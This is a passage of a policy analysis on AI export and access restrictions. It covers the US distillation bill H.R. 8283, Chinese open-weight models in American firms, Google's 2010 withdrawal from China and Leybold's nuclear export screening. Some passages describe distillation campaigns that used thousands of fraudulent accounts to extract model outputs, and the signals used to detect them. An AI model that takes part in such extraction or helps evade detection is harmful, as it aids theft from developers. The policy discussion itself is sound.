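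The introduced text also has a drafting flaw that could spare the companies it targets. The Entity List vote covers attackers that the government identifies after it completes its assessment. If the agencies take their full 180 days and vote on day 210, the vote covers only attackers they identify in the 30 days between. DeepSeek, Moonshot and the others would presumably be in the assessment itself, so the vote would not cover them, although the president could still sanction them. Just Security interprets the provision as covering everyone the assessment identifies, which is surely what the sponsors meant.

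### Who would have to check customers

H.R. 8283 would not require American providers to vet anyone or to keep blocking access from particular countries. They could voluntarily report attacks to the government in confidence and take part in its consultations.

In its cost estimate *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) found that the bill's sanctions would impose a duty on the private sector, because American firms would have to watch for sanctioned parties, report on their transactions and block their assets. CBO expected the sanctions to reach so few parties that the cost to firms would fall well below $214 million a year, the level at which Congress treats a mandate as significant. It estimated that the bill would cost the government $35 million through 2031 and require about five full-time employees.

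Sanctions on a developer would still strongly affect any American company that sells to it. OpenAI and SpaceXAI would have to refuse Moonshot, as Anthropic already does, if the president blocked it. They would also have a strong reason to check whether Moonshot was buying through relays or shell companies, since the Treasury can fine a company even if it did not know whom it was serving. Sanctions would thus indirectly encourage customer checks, but only for listed names and only if the president uses the power. Blocking Moonshot would not stop Ant's Singapore subsidiary from buying from any company willing to sell to it.

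An Entity List decision would do less if Commerce keeps its traditional view that hosted access is not an export. Just Security still expects a listing to make American cloud providers and intermediaries do more screening, presumably because some of what they supply does count as an export.

Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides proposed a softer measure in October, the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would direct NIST, the federal standards agency, to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026). Harrigan believes that China prefers to stay 6 to 12 months behind and copy American models for 5 to 10% of the cost, then pull ahead once the American industry runs short of money. If that is right, voluntary standards are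 a mild response. They could still help smaller companies and aggregators outside the Frontier Model Forum, which have less access to what the large developers have learned about spotting distillers. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the sharing that open-weight developers depend on.

### What the critics want changed

IAPS supports H.R. 8283 but wants it to go further. IAPS proposes that the government investigate the legal barriers that keep companies from sharing information, and that agencies be allowed to share what they learn with one another. It would also bar federal agencies from using the attackers' models and treat extraction as trade-secret theft, which would allow sanctions under a 2022 intellectual property law. The Schiff–Banks bill of July addresses the first proposal.

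Another think tank, the Center for Data Innovation, published nearly the opposite criticism. Maldonado's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* objects that the bill defines extraction too broadly. Under the bill, someone who trains a model on a closed model's answers without permission commits an attack if they get around an access control such as a country block, use false credentials, or break terms of service that forbid such training. Maldonado argues that a private contract should not decide who faces federal sanctions, since terms differ between companies, change often, and forbid some harmless conduct. She would limit the offence to account fraud combined with systematic extraction.

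The text supports her. Any foreigner who carries out an extraction attack counts as an "entity of concern", with or without a link to China. A three-person startup in Toronto that opened a Claude account in its own name and trained a small model on a few thousand of Claude's answers could therefore qualify for the same public list as MiniMax. The government would be unlikely to list it, but the startup's legal position would depend on a clause in Anthropic's terms that the company could change at any time.

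Maldonado and Just Security disagree about evidence. Just Security values the public list and the reports to Congress because ordinary sanctions rest on secret files and the public record does not yet show how much any laboratory depends on distillation. Maldonado expects the list to rely on the accusers' own disclosures and wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence for each name. The bill makes her worry more pressing because it would bar officials from publishing a company's confidential information without its permission. Anthropic could therefore help put a competitor on the list and then decide how much of Anthropic's evidence the competitor sees.

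Some of these problems are also reasons to let the companies handle distillation. A developer sees the traffic as it arrives and can change its defences in days. Anthropic reports that its October safeguards cut the harvesting of Claude's reasoning by 90% or more. H.R. 8283 had by then been waiting for a floor vote since April. Fedasiuk argues that nobody could enforce a ban on distillation, because any customer can turn a model's answers into training data, and that stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress but not end it. He thinks the US government should punish the fraud and already has the legal tools to do so. If he is right about the tools, H.R. 8283 would mainly add deadlines and publicity.

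The strongest reply is that a company can only close accounts. Just Security points out that Chinese laboratories gain a lot from distillation campaigns and risk very little, and that only the government can change that. When Anthropic caught MiniMax, MiniMax lost some accounts but kept the 13 million exchanges. This supports punishing foreign distillers, but it does not settle whether the law should also regulate whom American companies serve. The critics say little about that question because neither H.R. 8283 nor the October bill proposes such regulation.

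### Chinese models in American companies

By November 2026, part of Congress was at least as worried about American use of Chinese AI as about foreign access to American models. On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China published a joint report, with twelve recommendations, on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) lists several, including an American open-weight initiative, a standard for recording where a model came from, and a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver process. The ban would also cover the riskiest functions in critical infrastructure. The chairmen want scrutiny of American firms that sell labelled training data to Chinese laboratories, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese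 AI* (2026). Of the twelve recommendations, those on making illicit extraction costly take up about one page.

The report's case studies include three American companies that use Chinese models, though all three could legally have bought from any American developer. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor code editor, on a base model from Moonshot. If these companies found Chinese models good enough, a Chinese company shut out of Claude probably would too for similar work. This suggests that *s*, the share of blocked demand that finds an equal substitute, is high for tasks like customer support.

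The committees also found evidence that the Chinese military wants models that run offline, which American companies do not sell. IANS reports that for one project, the military wanted to install four Chinese companies' models on computers with no internet connection. A hosted American model cannot run on such computers, whatever its owner's policy. Access to Claude may still help the Chinese military indirectly, because its researchers have trained domestic models on the outputs of American models.

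The administration was considering a lighter measure in November. Officials had discussed making companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, three people told Reuters. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes the idea as a way to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support. Either measure would have little effect on Chinese developers' income, since Airbnb and DoorDash had paid them nothing. It would have more effect on their influence abroad, which is what the chairmen fear.

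### Where the wording came from

H.R. 8283 shows clear signs of the companies' influence. Anthropic published its account of the DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns on 23 February 2026, seven weeks before Huizenga introduced the bill. The bill lists kinds of evidence that officials may use to infer that someone is querying a model to copy it, and each closely matches something in that account.

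| Evidence the bill would allow | What Anthropic had reported in February |
|---|---|
| Volume, pattern, coordination or timing of requests | DeepSeek's accounts sent similar traffic at coordinated times |
| Concentration on specific abilities | Moonshot's requests were mostly about coding, tool use and agents |
| Coordinated use of many accounts | About 24,000 fraudulent accounts across the three campaigns |
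| Correlation with another model's development | Timing of MiniMax's requests matched its public product plans |

Volume and coordinated accounts are standard signs of online fraud, so a drafter who knew nothing of Anthropic might have thought of them. The match with another model's development schedule is much more specific.

The bill would also give the companies' country blocks legal weight. It defines a "fraudulent account network provider" as a foreign entity that knowingly supplies accounts to people whom a model owner's location rules would otherwise exclude. It exempts services that merely help people in restricted countries reach the internet for free expression. A reseller in Beijing could therefore face US sanctions for breaking Anthropic's location rules. If OpenAI added China to its list of supported countries, selling ChatGPT accounts there would fall outside the definition.

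The bill's 50% ownership threshold resembles Anthropic's ownership rule of September 2025 but comes from the Treasury. The bill counts a company as an affiliate if ownership reaches "50 percent or more in the aggregate, directly or indirectly", a formula the Treasury has applied to blocked persons in this form since 2014. Commerce adopted a similar test for the Entity List less than a month after Anthropic's announcement, then suspended it that November as part of a trade truce with Beijing. Anthropic's rule applies to companies *more* than half owned from unsupported countries, so a joint venture split evenly between a Chinese and a Singaporean partner can still buy Claude. The same venture would be an affiliate under the bill if the Chinese partner were an identified attacker.

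Anthropic's ownership test excludes every majority Chinese-owned company, while the bill's reaches only those connected to a particular wrongdoer. The bill defines its wider category of "entities of concern" by where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters, with no ownership percentage. The October bill does much the same. So Congress appears to have taken its definition of the offence partly from the companies, and its ownership test from existing sanctions law.

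Companies also supplied most of the public evidence. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, cited documents from Google, Anthropic and xAI in testimony to the House committee on China the day after the bill's introduction. WIRX's *Huizenga legislation seeks to prevent theft of AI technology from US firms*, a local radio story about the bill, names OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as the firms reporting the threat. Anthropic sent its letter to the Senate Banking Committee in June, too late to influence the House text.

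Congress was suspicious of China independently of the companies, however. Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’* reports on an April 2025 study in which the same House committee recommended restricting exports of AI models to China, five months before Anthropic's ownership rule. The companies probably influenced how Congress defined the problem more than whether it acted.

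### Forestalling a law or asking for one

The two main economic theories of how self-regulation affects law predict nearly opposite behaviour. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modelled companies that clean up voluntarily so that the public will not demand a law. People have to inform themselves, organise and lobby to get a law passed. Suppose a strict law would be worth 10 to the public, and the effort of campaigning for it would be equivalent to 4. If companies voluntarily deliver 6 of the 10, a law would add only 4, which is no more than the effort of campaigning. The companies then avoid the law while bearing only part of the burden it would have imposed. The three economists tested the idea on toxic emissions from American factories around 1990, and found that emissions fell faster in states with more members of environmental groups, where the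 threat of a law was greater.

This fits the AI cases badly. Anthropic, the company with the strictest rules, has asked for regulation of all frontier developers, and it publicised the distillation campaigns in a way bound to attract lawmakers. Its restraint also did not protect it from the June order, although officials were reacting to what Fable 5 could do, not who was buying it. Neither bill on distillation requires American companies to check their customers, which does fit if lawmakers believe the companies already do. But the administration's dislike of new restrictions would explain that just as well.

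The competing theory is that a company already bearing a cost will want the law to impose it on competitors. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman 1983) argues that a company can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure hurts its rivals more. Anthropic is a natural candidate because its ownership rule costs it revenue and its American competitors apparently had not copied the rule. A law that applied the rule to OpenAI and Google would cost Anthropic almost nothing and remove their advantage.

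That theory fits Anthropic's requests better than it fits the bills. H.R. 8283 would not stop OpenAI from selling to a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore. It would burden rivals in China and benefit every American developer with a closed model, which may be why OpenAI and Google also reported distillation even though they had no ownership rule to impose on others. A simpler explanation is that companies that have suffered fraud usually want the government's help.

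Reactions to a bill requiring every American developer to refuse majority Chinese-owned customers would distinguish between these explanations. If Anthropic only wants protection from distillers, it would likely care little about the bill. If it wants its competitors to bear the same costs, it would likely lobby hard for the bill and OpenAI would likely oppose it.

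## Google's withdrawal from China

Google stopped running a search engine in mainland China in 2010, long enough ago to see who took over its users, what those users lost, and whether Congress wrote the company's position into law. It made the change because it would no longer censor its results as Chinese law required, and it tried to keep serving mainland users from Hong Kong. Unlike the AI companies, it was not trying to deny China a technology, and it turned no customer away, so its exit was not strictly a voluntary access restriction. The case is a poor guide to whether refusing service weakens an adversary, but a good guide to how quickly a rival takes over the users and how long a company keeps to a principle that loses it money.

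### Four years of censored search

Google had offered a Chinese-language site since 2000, run from servers abroad. Chinese internet providers filtered the traffic, which made the site slow and unreliable. Schrage (2006), in *Testimony of Google Inc*, told Congress that google.com was unreachable from China about 10% of the time. Its pages took more than seven times as long to load as those of Baidu, the leading Chinese search engine. Baidu's market share rose from 2.5% in 2003 to 46% in 2005, while Google's fell below 30%.

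Google could fix this only by running servers inside China, and the licence to do so required it to censor results. In January 2006 it opened google.cn, where it left out results that Chinese law forbade and told users when it had done so. It estimated the filtering would affect fewer than 2% of searches. Google kept Gmail and its blogging service out of China because a government can demand data stored on its territory. Schrage, a Google vice president, argued that if the company stayed out, its market share would shrink towards zero and Chinese users would have to rely on search companies that cared less about access to information.

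In December 2009 Google discovered that hackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property. According to Google's *A new approach to China* (2010), the attackers also wanted to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, and had targeted at least twenty other large companies. They got into only two Gmail accounts, where they saw subject lines but not the text of messages. On 12 January 2010 Google announced that it would no longer censor google.cn. It said it would ask the Chinese government whether it could legally run an unfiltered search engine, and acknowledged that it might have to close its offices in China.

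The Chinese government insisted on censorship, so on 22 March Google began redirecting visitors from google.cn to its Hong Kong site, where it offered uncensored search for mainland users. Google's *A new approach to China: an update* (2010) called this "entirely legal" and promised to keep research and sales staff in China. By June, officials objected to the redirect and Google's licence was about to expire, so the company had to compromise again, and it kept its licence. eWeek's *Google to Cease Google.hk Redirect, Bowing to Pressure in China* describes the compromise, a google.cn page that linked to the Hong Kong site and so required one more click from users.

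The Chinese government ended the arrangement four years later by blocking Google and all its services on 1 June 2014, according to Zheng and Wang, two management researchers at the University of Hong Kong. It has not lifted the block since.

### Baidu takes the users

The research firm Analysys International tracked the market through 2010. The table combines its figures from *Google loses out in Chinese search engine market* (2010) and AFP's *Baidu edges ahead in Chinese online market* (2011).

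| Quarter of 2010 | Google | Baidu |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 30.9% | 64% |
| April to June | 24.2% | 70% |
| July to September | 21.6% | 73% |
| October to December | 19.6% | 75.5% |

Google lost 11.3 points and Baidu gained 11.5, so nearly all of Google's loss went to Baidu. Investors had expected this. China Digital Times noted that Baidu's American shares rose about 50% between Google's threat in January and the redirect in March.

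These shares probably measure advertising revenue. Google's share of searches was smaller. *Baidu widens search market share over Google, Bing and Yahoo in 2009* (Tech Wire Asia, 2010) puts it at 18.9% in 2009, down 1.8 points that year, against Baidu's 76%. Google was therefore already losing search share before it left, though much more slowly than afterwards.

Google's income held up because the market was growing so fast. Chinese search was worth 2.67 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2010 and 3.85 billion in the fourth. If the market shares measure revenue, Google's revenue rose 17%, from about 646 million yuan to 755 million, while its share fell.

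Google's shares of search use and search revenue in China later diverged. *Panda Games* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2018) puts Google's share at 5% in 2012 and 1.7% in 2013. Those figures presumably measure use, because China Internet Watch's *Search Engine Market Update Q3 2013* gives Google 12 to 14% of revenue in the third quarter of 2013. Chinese companies were still paying Google for advertisements that reached customers abroad. At 14% of a $1.84 billion market, Google took in about $258 million that quarter, more than twice its estimated $115 million at the end of 2010, despite having lost nearly all of its Chinese audience. Anthropic gives up this kind of income too, because its ownership rule excludes Chinese exporters' foreign offices as well as users in China.

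In *US Technology Companies Should Keep Operating in China* (2026), the Washington think tank ITIF reports that American companies in China sold 70% of what they produced there in 2023, worth $441 billion, to Chinese customers. It expects Chinese firms to capture those sales if the Americans leave. Baidu's gains fit that prediction, but Google had one strong local rival in search and almost no foreign ones. In other industries, European or Japanese companies would probably take some of the sales.

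### The companies that stayed

Microsoft has kept its search engine Bing, launched in 2009, available in China by censoring it. In 2023, researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found that Bing's rules for censoring political searches in China were broader than Baidu's. Microsoft gained little from Google's exit at first, since Baidu took the users. By November 2025, though, Bing had 33% of desktop searches in China to Baidu's 39%, and 6% of mobile searches, according to StatCounter figures in The Egg's *Google Drops to 2% Market Share in China*. These figures are rough. StatCounter counts visits to websites that carry its code, probably few of them Chinese, and it gives the Russian search engine Yandex an implausible 8% on Chinese phones. Still, Microsoft apparently has a real business in the part of the market where Google was strongest, and it needed both Google's refusal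 to censor and China's block to build it.

Yahoo's experience was much worse. In 2004 it gave the Chinese authorities information about the journalist Shi Tao's e-mail account. Shi was sentenced to ten years in prison for posting a government order that barred the media from marking the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre, as InternetNews' *Search's China Syndrome* recounts. Yahoo handed its Chinese business to Alibaba in 2005 and ended its last services in mainland China in November 2021, citing an increasingly difficult business and legal environment.

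LinkedIn, the professional network that Microsoft bought in 2016, opened a censored Chinese version in 2014. In 2021 it drew criticism for hiding foreign journalists' profiles from Chinese users. It replaced the site that year with a job-search app that had no social feed, then closed the app in August 2023.

LinkedIn's cooperation kept it in China for about nine years. If Google had continued censoring, it might have lasted as long as Bing or no longer than LinkedIn, so by refusing it probably gave up less than a permanent place in the world's largest internet market.

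Google itself reconsidered its withdrawal. The Intercept's *Google Plans to Launch Censored Search Engine in China, Leaked Documents Reveal* (2018) disclosed Project Dragonfly, a search app for Android phones that would block websites and search terms about human rights, democracy, religion and peaceful protest. Work began in spring 2017 and sped up after Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, met a senior Chinese official that December. Human rights groups, Google's own employees, US senators and Vice President Mike Pence opposed the project (Gallagher, *Leaked Transcript of Private Meeting Contradicts Google's Official Story on China*, 2018).

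On 16 July 2019 a Google vice president, Karan Bhatia, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had "terminated" the project. BuzzFeed News reported that he did not rule out other products for China. Google's principle had lasted about seven years before its managers tried to drop it, and they seem to have returned to it because of the leak and the protests. An AI company's voluntary block could end the same way, but more quietly, because the company can reopen a market by editing a list.

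### What Chinese users lost

Baidu was a weak replacement for Google as a source of foreign information. Wang, Yu and Zhang write that it ranked Chinese-language pages higher, checked their quality less, and let advertisers pay for the top positions. Medical advertising was the most harmful example. In 2016 Wei Zexi, a 21-year-old student with a rare cancer, died after an expensive and ineffective treatment at a Beijing hospital he had found at the top of Baidu's results. He had written that an acquaintance in the United States searched on Google and learned that researchers there had abandoned the treatment because it rarely worked. Regulators then ordered Baidu to stop ranking medical results mainly by how much advertisers paid, and to limit advertisements to 30% of a page.

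Baidu's medical advertising business predated Google's exit. Chinese state television exposed unlicensed medical advertisers on Baidu in 2008, when google.cn was still competing for the same users. Google had a poor record too, forfeiting $500 million in 2011 for showing Americans illegal advertisements from Canadian pharmacies. In 2016, a patient in Wei's position lacked Google's results as a second opinion because the government was by then blocking them.

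### Did losing Google slow Chinese innovation?

Several teams of economists and management researchers have treated the loss of Google as a natural experiment, an outside event that affects some people but not others who are otherwise similar. Each team compares how the affected and unaffected groups changed. For example, if patenting grew by 10% after the event at firms that depended on Google and by 30% at other firms, the researchers would attribute the difference to the loss.

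In *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation* (*Management Science*, 2022), Kong, Lin and colleagues compared Chinese firms that had cited foreign patents before Google's exit in 2010 with firms that had not. They found that the exit was followed by a large and lasting fall in the number and quality of patents among the firms that relied on foreign knowledge.

The appendix to *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation* illustrates how a search engine could matter this much. The researchers searched for a U.S. patent number on Google and Baidu. Google returned pages about the patent. Baidu treated the number as a parcel tracking code in one search and as an amount of foreign currency in another.

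Zheng and Wang (*Strategic Management Journal*, 2020) studied the Chinese government's block of Google in June 2014. Using patents filed in the United States, they compared inventors in China with inventors of similar technologies in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore. After the block, inventors in China drew on ideas closer to what they already knew, and the economic value of their inventions fell.

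Sun (2024), in *Damocles's Switchboard*, also studied 2014, but looked at that year's whole wave of blocking, which covered most of the world's popular websites. Wang, Yu and Zhang studied investors, who also rely on search to check what companies tell them.

| Study | Event | Compared with | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues | Google's exit, dated to 2012 in this test | Chinese firms that had not cited foreign patents | Patents −29%, citations to them −38% |
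| Zheng and Wang | China's block of Google, June 2014 | Similar inventors elsewhere in East Asia and Singapore | Narrower search, less valuable patents |
| Sun | China's wave of blocking, 2014 | Chinese papers in fields that lean less on earlier literature | Citations about −10% |
| Sun | The same | American papers | Citations about −22% |
| Wang and colleagues | Google's exit, March 2010 | Chinese companies' announcements about domestic deals | Rosier announcements about foreign deals |

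Kong and colleagues' figures come from a statistical check in which they moved the event from 2010 to 2012. Their model gives a coefficient of −0.345 for the logarithm of one plus the number of patents. Because *e* to the power −0.345 is 0.71, this corresponds to the 29% decline. The coefficient for citations is −0.482, which gives a 38% decline. The effect on independent inventors was much smaller, about 2% fewer patents.

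The estimate stays large when the date moves by two years, which confirms that the two groups of firms drifted apart but not that Google's withdrawal was the cause. If they were drifting apart for some other reason, any date in those years would produce an effect. One plausible reason is that Chinese governments were subsidising patents heavily. Firms that had never cited a foreign patent probably had few patents of any kind, so their patenting could grow quickly from a low base. The firms that cited foreign patents would then look worse by comparison even if they had lost nothing.

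Kong and colleagues have evidence against this explanation. The affected firms also began to cite fewer foreign patents, and the drop was larger among firms with few other sources of foreign information. Patent subsidies would not obviously cause either pattern. Some of the 29% is therefore probably real, though the exact figure is uncertain.

It is harder to tell whether Google or the Chinese government caused the loss. From 2010 to 2014 mainland users could still reach Google, but through the same Chinese filters that had made it slow and unreliable before 2006. Wang, Yu and Zhang write that China banned all Google searches on 30 March 2010 and has blocked them ever since. That cannot be right, because three months later Google was still arguing with officials over a page that mainly sent people to its Hong Kong search engine. The March outage was evidently short.

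For four years, Google's refusal to censor and China's filtering operated together, and Kong and colleagues measured their combined effect. The effect was stronger in regions with local web filters, which suggests that the government was responsible for a good part of it. Zheng and Wang, and Sun, measured the government's blocking alone. None of these researchers isolated the effect of Google's own decision. Google's critics could fairly reply that China might never have blocked a search engine that kept censoring, as it has mostly left Bing alone. On that view, the loss would not have happened without Google's decision, even if the government's blocking completed it.

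Sun also found that about two and a half years after the 2014 blocking began, Chinese companies that depend on data had 26% more revenue than comparable Chinese companies, because users who could not reach foreign websites took their business and data to local ones. Commentators have made a similar claim about Chinese AI developers since the American blocks. But Sun found no such gain when she compared Chinese data companies with American ones, which grew faster even without the Chinese market.

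These studies give some support to the idea that denying a tool can slow an adversary's research. Baidu replaced Google for local news and shopping, but not for patents and scientific papers. In terms of the denied share, *s* was close to 1 for most searches and much lower for inventors. Leakage was also low, because a government that controls the network can enforce a block far better than a foreign company can. Sun notes that in 2018 only 5% of China's urban residents reported trying to get around the government's controls. Ordinary researchers and inventors lost the most from Google's absence, and nothing in these studies suggests that the Chinese military was among them.

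### A code of conduct but no law

In February 2006, weeks after google.cn opened, two House subcommittees questioned Google, Yahoo, Microsoft and Cisco about their work in China, in a hearing published as *The Internet in China* (2006). Lawmakers were already circulating a draft of the Global Online Freedom Act. Early versions would have barred American companies from storing users' personal data in countries that the State Department listed as restricting the internet, and required the companies to report what they censored. In April a witness told the House International Relations Committee (2006) that the draft was leading it into conflict with the four companies.

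Although Google already met the data rule in China, where it hosted no e-mail, Schrage did not ask for the rule to be applied to Google's rivals. He told the hearing that internet companies were working on their own common principles, and he asked the government to treat foreign censorship as a barrier to trade.

Those principles became the Global Network Initiative, which Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded in October 2008 with human rights groups, universities and investors. Members promise to interpret government demands for censorship and user data narrowly, and to let independent assessors review how they handle those demands. They do not promise to leave a country that insists on censorship. When Google withdrew from China in 2010, the American domain name seller GoDaddy stopped registering new Chinese web addresses the same week, but Microsoft continued to censor Bing.

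The bill's sponsor, Representative Chris Smith, reintroduced it several times until 2013. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved one version in October 2007, but Congress never passed the bill. A later version would have required internet companies listed on American stock exchanges to report on their human rights practices, but would have exempted members of the Global Network Initiative. The companies' voluntary code would then have become a way to comply with the law.

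Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett theorize that companies improve their conduct so that the public will not demand a law. This history fits their theory better than the AI cases do. The companies offered a code soon after the bill was introduced, which gave lawmakers a reason to wait. But the bill would also have made it hard for American companies to do business in China at all, and that may have been enough to stop it. Google's exit did not revive the bill, although it was the most dramatic stand any American internet company had taken against Chinese censorship.

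A bill's progress seems to depend more on whom it would burden than on what companies do voluntarily. H.R. 8283, the distillation bill, would mainly punish foreign developers, and it cleared its House committee a week after its introduction. The Global Online Freedom Act would have restrained American companies, and it took twenty months from its first draft to clear committee. A law requiring every American AI developer to refuse Chinese-owned customers would burden American companies too, so it would probably face the same resistance.

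## Exporters that screen their own customers

In 1992 Leybold, a German manufacturer of vacuum pumps and furnaces, began refusing orders it could legally have filled because it suspected that its goods would help build nuclear weapons. Many ordinary factories use vacuum equipment, but so do gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for power stations or bombs. Few companies could make what Leybold made, whereas Google's Chinese users could quickly switch to Baidu. Leybold's refusals therefore had a better chance of denying the buyer something, provided it could work out who the buyer really was.

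### The scandals before the charter

David Albright's *Creation of Leybold's Internal Compliance System* (2002) recounts how Leybold supplied nuclear programmes in Iraq, Pakistan and South Africa that were outside international inspection in the 1970s and 1980s. The Christian Science Monitor's *Alleged Nuclear Exports* lists equipment for handling uranium during enrichment that was sold to Pakistan between 1983 and 1986 through a specially created Swiss subsidiary. German enforcement did little to discourage such trade. Wisconsin Project's *Asia's Nuclear Nightmare* describes an exporter who illegally sent sixty truckloads of parts out of Freiburg, paid a $10,000 fine and stayed in business.

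After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found Leybold welding machines in Iraq's secret centrifuge programme, and the agency named the company that December (Los Angeles Times, 1991). How much Leybold had known is still unclear. The inspectors first thought that two of the welders had fittings made specially for centrifuge parts. Leybold said they were standard fittings for tubes, and the inspectors came to consider this "plausible", according to *Building a Corporate Nonproliferation Ethic* (Albright and Gray, 1993). But in 2002 Albright cited an Iraqi official's trip report as evidence that Leybold staff knew Iraq wanted a foundry to make uranium metal for weapons. Iraq never bought the foundry, and investigations in Germany and the United States led to no successful prosecutions.

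Leybold's officials said that the company had lost significant business in Japan and the United States because of the press coverage. In October 1990 the company installed new management and fired some staff, including a very senior official. After the Gulf War, Germany tightened its export law and made every exporter name a senior executive who would be personally liable for illegal sales. Leybold opened a central export control office in May 1991 and announced its charter in March 1992. Lost customers probably started the reform, since the new managers arrived before the stricter law, though they may have expected it. The threat of personal liability must have helped keep the reform going.

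Fear seems to be the usual motive for going beyond the law. Hund and Seward (2008), in *Broadening Industry Governance to Include Nonproliferation*, interviewed exporters for an American government laboratory and found that a major reason was the fear of getting caught in a violation. Leybold's American export control manager told them that the company had thought about what it could lose but had never compared the costs and benefits in dollars. Anthropic is unusual in having adopted its ownership rule without a comparable scandal.

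### What Leybold refused

Under the charter, Leybold would not supply goods, technology or services, even if the export was legal, if it had reason to believe that the customer would use them for nuclear weapons or the missiles to carry them. The rule covered countries outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without full-scope safeguards (IAEA inspection of all their nuclear activities), and countries that were "sensitive" for other reasons. Leybold also promised not to supply buyers in Germany if it suspected that they would pass the goods on.

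Leybold borrowed its safeguards test from governments. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, already required full-scope safeguards before its members sold nuclear equipment. Leybold applied the test to dual-use goods, where governments had kept more discretion. American officials told Albright and Gray that the group was moving towards the same condition for the 65 items on its dual-use list. The group's guidelines still treat safeguards as one factor for governments to weigh in dual-use sales, so on this point Leybold went further than the governments ever did.

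The result was close to an embargo on dual-use exports to Israel, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Syria. The last four had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted full-scope safeguards, at least on paper, so Leybold could exclude them only by classing them as "sensitive". Iraq had just shown that a country could sign the treaty and still pursue nuclear weapons.

A supplier can still withhold spare parts after it has sold the equipment. In 1992, Leybold refused to sell Israel's Soreq Nuclear Research Center parts for about 100 vacuum pumps it had supplied over twenty years, although German law allowed the sale. Soreq replied that nobody else made compatible heating elements and that some of the pumps might stop for good. Substitution (*s*) for those parts was near zero, at least until Soreq replaced the pumps or had someone copy the parts.

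The other refusal was more expensive. Leybold sold India's Department of Atomic Energy a furnace for a civilian fuel plant, then declined to start up the furnace. American law did not apply, but American officials had strongly advised against starting it, so the decision was not purely Leybold's own. India accused the company of breaking its contract and threatened to reconsider all business with it. Leybold paid the fuel plant a substantial penalty.

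By mid-1993, the policy had cost Leybold tens of millions of Deutsche marks. Ralf Wirtz, who later ran export control for Leybold's parent, Oerlikon, told Hund and Seward that Leybold had turned away about €25 million (49 million marks) in component sales alone between 1993 and 2003, but he thought the benefits outweighed the lost sales. The policy has lasted longer than Google's refusal to censor. Leybold was still asking for declarations from end users in 2017. Oerlikon no longer owns Leybold, but it still tells customers in its *Trade Control* that its self-restraint "prevails over commercial interest".

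### How the company spotted front companies

A secret weapons programme rarely orders in its own name, so Leybold checked each sale several times between the price request and shipment. One form had 26 questions, including whether an intermediary was involved, whether the customer was offering unusually good terms, and whether Leybold's staff could see the rest of the customer's plant. The shipping department could not release any order, even to a customer in Germany, without the central office's signature. By 1993 the office had handled about 3,500 cases.

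Leybold also kept a database of enquiries, which helped it recognise a refused buyer who came back under another name. After it turned down an order from India, a trading company in Bangkok asked for the same goods, and later so did a firm in Moscow. The company refused both. Its export control chief said this had happened "more than once".

Albright, Brannan and Scheel (2009) describe such a check by a manufacturer's central office in *Detecting the Barrage Approach to Illicit Procurement*. In October 2006 a trading company that they suspected of buying for Pakistan's enrichment programme sent identical enquiries for vacuum pumps and repair kits to the European manufacturer's sales agents in Germany, the Netherlands and France. A firm in Dubai then sent the manufacturer's German and Singapore offices a request that the first company had already made. The individual items were often not subject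 to export controls, so each sales agent saw an ordinary enquiry. The central office saw all the enquiries together, told the agents not to supply the goods, and notified the authorities.

The manufacturer estimated that less than 0.1% of the enquiries it received came from smuggling networks. Such a low rate makes screening hard even with good forms. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 enquiries are illicit, and that a check catches nine of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It flags about 109 enquiries, so somebody has to investigate about 100 honest customers, most of whom will resent it. Leybold could manage this because it sold expensive equipment in modest numbers.

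Leybold also passed suspicious enquiries to the German authorities and to the IAEA. Sharing may be more useful than refusing to sell, since a buyer turned away by one company can try another, and a tip can lead the government to stop that sale too. Wirtz compared each enquiry to one piece of a puzzle. Hund and Seward found no American company that shared enquiries in this way, and attributed this largely to worries about commercial secrets.

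When Leybold asked the German and American governments about particular buyers, it struggled in several cases to get reliable, timely answers. Neither government kept a central database of front companies, and much of what they knew was classified.

### How buyers got around the checks

Middlemen remained the weak point. Wirtz told Hund and Seward that middlemen were usually surprised when he turned them down, but that 98% understood why and came back with the details he needed to make the sale. Most of these buyers were probably honest, but a dishonest one would have learned from the same conversation what evidence the company wanted.

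A. Q. Khan, the chief of Pakistan's nuclear programme, said in a 1999 interview that companies in Japan, Singapore and elsewhere had bought equipment for it at commissions of 15 to 25% of the original price, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, which Albright founded. These commissions raised the programme's costs, whereas blocked users in China pay less for resold access to Claude than ordinary customers do. But even an extra 25% on a vacuum pump is a small sum for a state that wants a nuclear weapon.

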